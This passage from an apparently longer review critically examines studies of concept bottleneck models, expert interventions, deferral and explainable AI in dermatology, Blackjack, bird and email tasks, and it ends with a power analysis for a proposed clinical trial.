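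The evidence for this improvement is fairly weak. The p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, which only looks for an improvement, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The researchers ran several such tests and report no correction for multiple comparisons. According to the paper's methods section, the two models predicted 99.8% and 96.4% of concepts correctly, but the results section gives these figures as the models' accuracies. The recommended moves were right 98.9% and 81.3% of the time, so players had much more reason to distrust the second model than the results section implies.

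Dermatologists have tested an AI system that explains its melanoma diagnoses with features they use themselves. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, report that the explanations increased dermatologists' trust and confidence. In a 2025 study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and moles. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 2.8 percentage points higher with the explanations than with an ordinary AI system. If melanomas and moles were equally common, this would mean one more correct diagnosis in about 36 images.

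This is the best evidence that explanations in a specialist's own terms improve diagnosis. However, the system explained a diagnosis it had already made, and such an explanation could help a dermatologist by justifying a correct diagnosis. A concept question cannot help her in that way, because she has to supply a missing finding herself.

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, another study from 2025, used explanations that show where to look without naming a feature. Six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, first alone, then with the model's prediction and confidence, and then with boxes around the regions that had contributed most to the prediction. The title reports faster and more accurate screening, but three of the six readers also co-wrote the paper, so independent readers would provide stronger evidence.

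### Letting people change the concepts

Furby and colleagues also tested a CBM on 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each classified ten images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts and was right on 70% of these images. All participants could change its concept values with sliders and watch the label update, and half also saw heat maps of the image regions behind each concept.

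The seven participants who chose to use the sliders were 78.6% accurate (55 of 70 answers), and the five who chose not to were 78.0% accurate (39 of 50). Chance easily explains the difference (p = 0.46), and one fewer correct answer among the seven would have reversed the order. Nobody worked without the model, so the experiment cannot show whether these doctors would have done as well alone.

The doctors' answers matched the model's first label 65.6% of the time with interventions and 81.8% without. Furby and colleagues conclude that interventions helped the doctors adjust their trust, because 65.6% is close to the model's 70% accuracy. But these percentages compare images rather than doctors. They are consistent with matches on 21 of the 32 images where someone changed a concept and 72 of the other 88. A doctor who already disagrees with the label has more reason to change the concepts,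 so the disagreement may have led to the intervention.

A person can also agree with a model about as often as the model is right and still be inaccurate. Suppose a model labels seven of ten images correctly, and a doctor agrees with seven of its labels, including all three mistakes. She is then right on only four images.

Correcting concepts often did not improve the model's label. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 interventions changed the label. Concept accuracy mostly improved or stayed about the same, while label accuracy mostly stayed about the same or fell. In Blackjack, corrections improved the label only for the less accurate model. Furby and colleagues suspect that people and the model rely on different concepts. The researchers also classified 45 of the doctors' 93 interventions as adjustments to explore the model or express uncertainty, not as corrections.

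The paper is inconsistent about whether Blackjack players who intervened made better moves. The text describes a trend towards higher accuracy among players who intervened, but the table gives 83.3% for them and 84.7% for those who did not. The two rows are probably swapped, because the overall average of 83.6% fits only if the 23 players who intervened scored 84.7% and the 81 who did not scored 83.3%. The difference was not statistically significant.

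Bogani and colleagues found a clearer benefit on birds than on emails. Participants were right on 88% of the birds for which they changed at least one concept and on 79% of the others. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Corrections could do little to improve the email model's accuracy, which on the full test set was 92.3% with its own concept values and about 93% with the annotated ones. A developer can run the same check before recruiting anyone. If even perfect answers to concept questions don't improve the model's labels, people's answers can hardly do so.

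The email concepts were also vaguer. When two of the researchers independently judged the concepts in the test items, they agreed on 90% of the values for birds but only 74% for emails. If careful readers often disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone", an expert's answer has limited value.

About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with birds). Excluding those 30 from the bird group raised its accuracy from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). But the remaining 56 people had chosen to use the feature and may have been more motivated, while the label-only group still included people who would have ignored the concepts. With everyone included, the difference was four points and not significant.

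Bogani and colleagues argue that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement on emails. This is only partly convincing, since motivation may matter more when people have to study unfamiliar birds than when they read emails. The full comparison is therefore better evidence of what happens when a clinic offers the feature, and the higher figure is weak evidence of what might happen if everyone used it. Deferral could test that directly, because everyone would be asked the question.

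The bird experiment also had uneven exclusions. The researchers removed 209 of the 551 recruits, mostly for failing attention checks. Of those who failed, 130 were in the group without AI support and 9 in the group with changeable concepts. If the excluded people were careless, the remaining group without support was unusually attentive, and the measured benefit of concepts is too low. The researchers suggest instead that people without support overlooked the checks because they were not used to reading text on the screen. To balance the groups, they assigned the last 151 recruits to particular conditions instead of at random. The results were the same for the first 400 recruits alone.

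### Errors that people leave alone

Participants changed only 22% of the wrongly detected concepts in the emails and 33% in the birds. They also changed some correctly detected concepts, 9% in the emails and 5% in the birds. Correct values are usually far more common, so these changes can outnumber the corrections. If 10 of 100 bird concepts were wrong, participants would correct about three and change four or five correct ones. Some of these changes were probably trials, because the instructions invited people to see how the label would change.

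A flag on doubtful concepts might lead people to correct more errors. It might also make them stop checking the concepts without a flag. Neither Bogani and colleagues nor Furby and colleagues tested flags, so the size of both effects is unknown, but an example shows how they trade off. Suppose people normally correct 33 of 100 wrong concepts. With flags, they correct 80% of the flagged errors and only 5% of the others:

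| Errors flagged, out of 100 | Flagged errors corrected | Other errors corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 20 |

With these invented rates, flags help only if they cover at least about 37 of the 100 errors. An overconfident model could easily flag fewer. The expert might also assume that unflagged values are reliable, even where a Deferring CBM predicted the concept itself only because she would do no better.

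Visible concept errors can also make people reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of birds that the model had classified correctly, Bogani and colleagues found that participants who could see the concepts but not change them tended to reject the right species more often as the number of wrong concepts rose. Participants who could change the concepts showed no such tendency. The difference between the two groups was significant, but the effect within each group was uncertain. If the effect is real, letting people correct concepts is useful even when the label stays the same, because they can fix an error without rejecting the model's answer.

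### Confidence, trust and workload

People can feel more confident or trust a model more without making better decisions. In the email task, Bogani and colleagues found no difference in confidence between the four groups. In the bird task, median confidence on a scale from 0 to 6 was 4 with changeable concepts and 3 without support. Accuracy was also higher with changeable concepts, so the extra confidence was at least partly justified.

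The trust questionnaire showed no significant overall difference between the groups with AI support in either experiment. But people who had changed concepts gave lower ratings to one of its eight statements, that the system could do the task better than a novice. They had probably noticed the system's mistakes. Somewhat lower trust may be appropriate for a model that is wrong on two items in ten.

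Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often people agreed with the model. In Blackjack, players who changed a concept agreed with the model's first recommendation 76.7% of the time and with its last one 83.3%. The researchers interpret the increase as greater trust. But players could also agree more often without trusting the model more, by adjusting the concepts until it recommends the move they already prefer.

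Trusting a model more can also make people less accurate. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested a breast cancer system on 28 healthcare professionals. High confidence scores greatly increased their trust in the system, but also made them rely on it too much, and their diagnostic accuracy fell. A deferral message that quotes a high accuracy for the model could likewise lead experts to rely too much on the model, and make more errors, on the concepts it does not defer.

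Experience may protect people from being misled by explanations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes Xu and colleagues' experiments on skin diagnosis, in which explanations made lay participants more likely to follow an AI system's advice uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. The results for emails, sparrows and Blackjack may therefore overstate how much explanations would mislead a dermatologist. They may also overstate how much explanations would help her, since she already knows which features to look for.

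In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics used a system that let them trace a patient's risk over time and inspect the factors behind it. They reported less mental workload and more confidence, but their diagnostic accuracy was about the same as before and their total time did not change significantly. Senior clinicians took slightly longer and spent time using these features to compare the system's reasoning with their own.

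Deferral may make cases feel harder. On a scale from 1 to 4, clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gave the affected cases an average difficulty of 1.27 with deferrals, 1.20 with every score visible and 1.17 without the model. The median time for the whole survey was 20 minutes in the deferral group and 19 minutes in the other group. In the eye-tracking study, dermatologists showed signs of greater mental effort when they disagreed with the AI system and when the lesion was complex. A model that defers mainly complex lesions would therefore give its expert a more tiring set of cases than usual.

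Deferral saves time mostly because nobody has to look at the cases the model handles alone. Bondi and colleagues estimate that deferring 1% of the Serengeti images would cut the work from 302 hours a month to at most 3. This exaggerates the saving, because the 302-hour figure is based on ten seconds for every image, while the researchers estimate one second for an easy image. At one second per easy image, the work would still fall from about 33 hours to 3. None of these experiments timed a question about a single concept. A dermatologist could plausibly answer such a question faster than she could make a diagnosis, but she may have to study the whole lesion before she can judge its vessels.

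### Designing the direct test

Comparing the three groups described at the start would show whether a concept question helps, but not why. The question could draw the dermatologist's attention to the vessels, or the model could use her answer to improve the label. To separate these effects, the researchers could record her own diagnosis after she answers the question and before she sees the updated label. If her diagnosis is better than in the group with a plain deferral, the question helped by directing her attention. Any further improvement in the updated label would come from the model.

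A fourth group could answer questions about randomly chosen concepts. Any question might make a dermatologist look more carefully, just as merely mentioning a deferral seems to have done for the Serengeti participants. Comparison with this group is therefore needed to show whether the model's choice of concept matters.

The model should decide what to defer without access to the true diagnoses. Jabbour and colleagues used the diagnoses to choose what to defer so that they could study clinicians' reactions separately from the quality of the selection, but a real model would also defer some concepts it had right and keep some it had wrong. The test should include lesions with errors that the model does not flag, to measure whether people overlook them. The group without messages should see its lesions in the same mixed order as the others, because otherwise fatigue could look like an effect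 of the model.

Such a trial would need many more specialists than the dermatology experiment by Furby and colleagues had. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 78% to 83% at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about 980 decisions if all decisions were independent. But one clinician's results are usually somewhat correlated. With 20 lesions per clinician and a correlation of 0.05, each group would need about 1,900 decisions from 96 clinicians. Three groups would then require about 290 clinicians, slightly more than Jabbour and colleagues recruited, and four groups about 385.

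These numbers would be smaller if every clinician received every kind of message, on different lesions, because each clinician would be compared with herself. But the effects of a message could carry over to later lesions. A dermatologist who has just answered a question about irregular vessels may look for them on the next lesion without a prompt, which would make the question seem less useful than it is.
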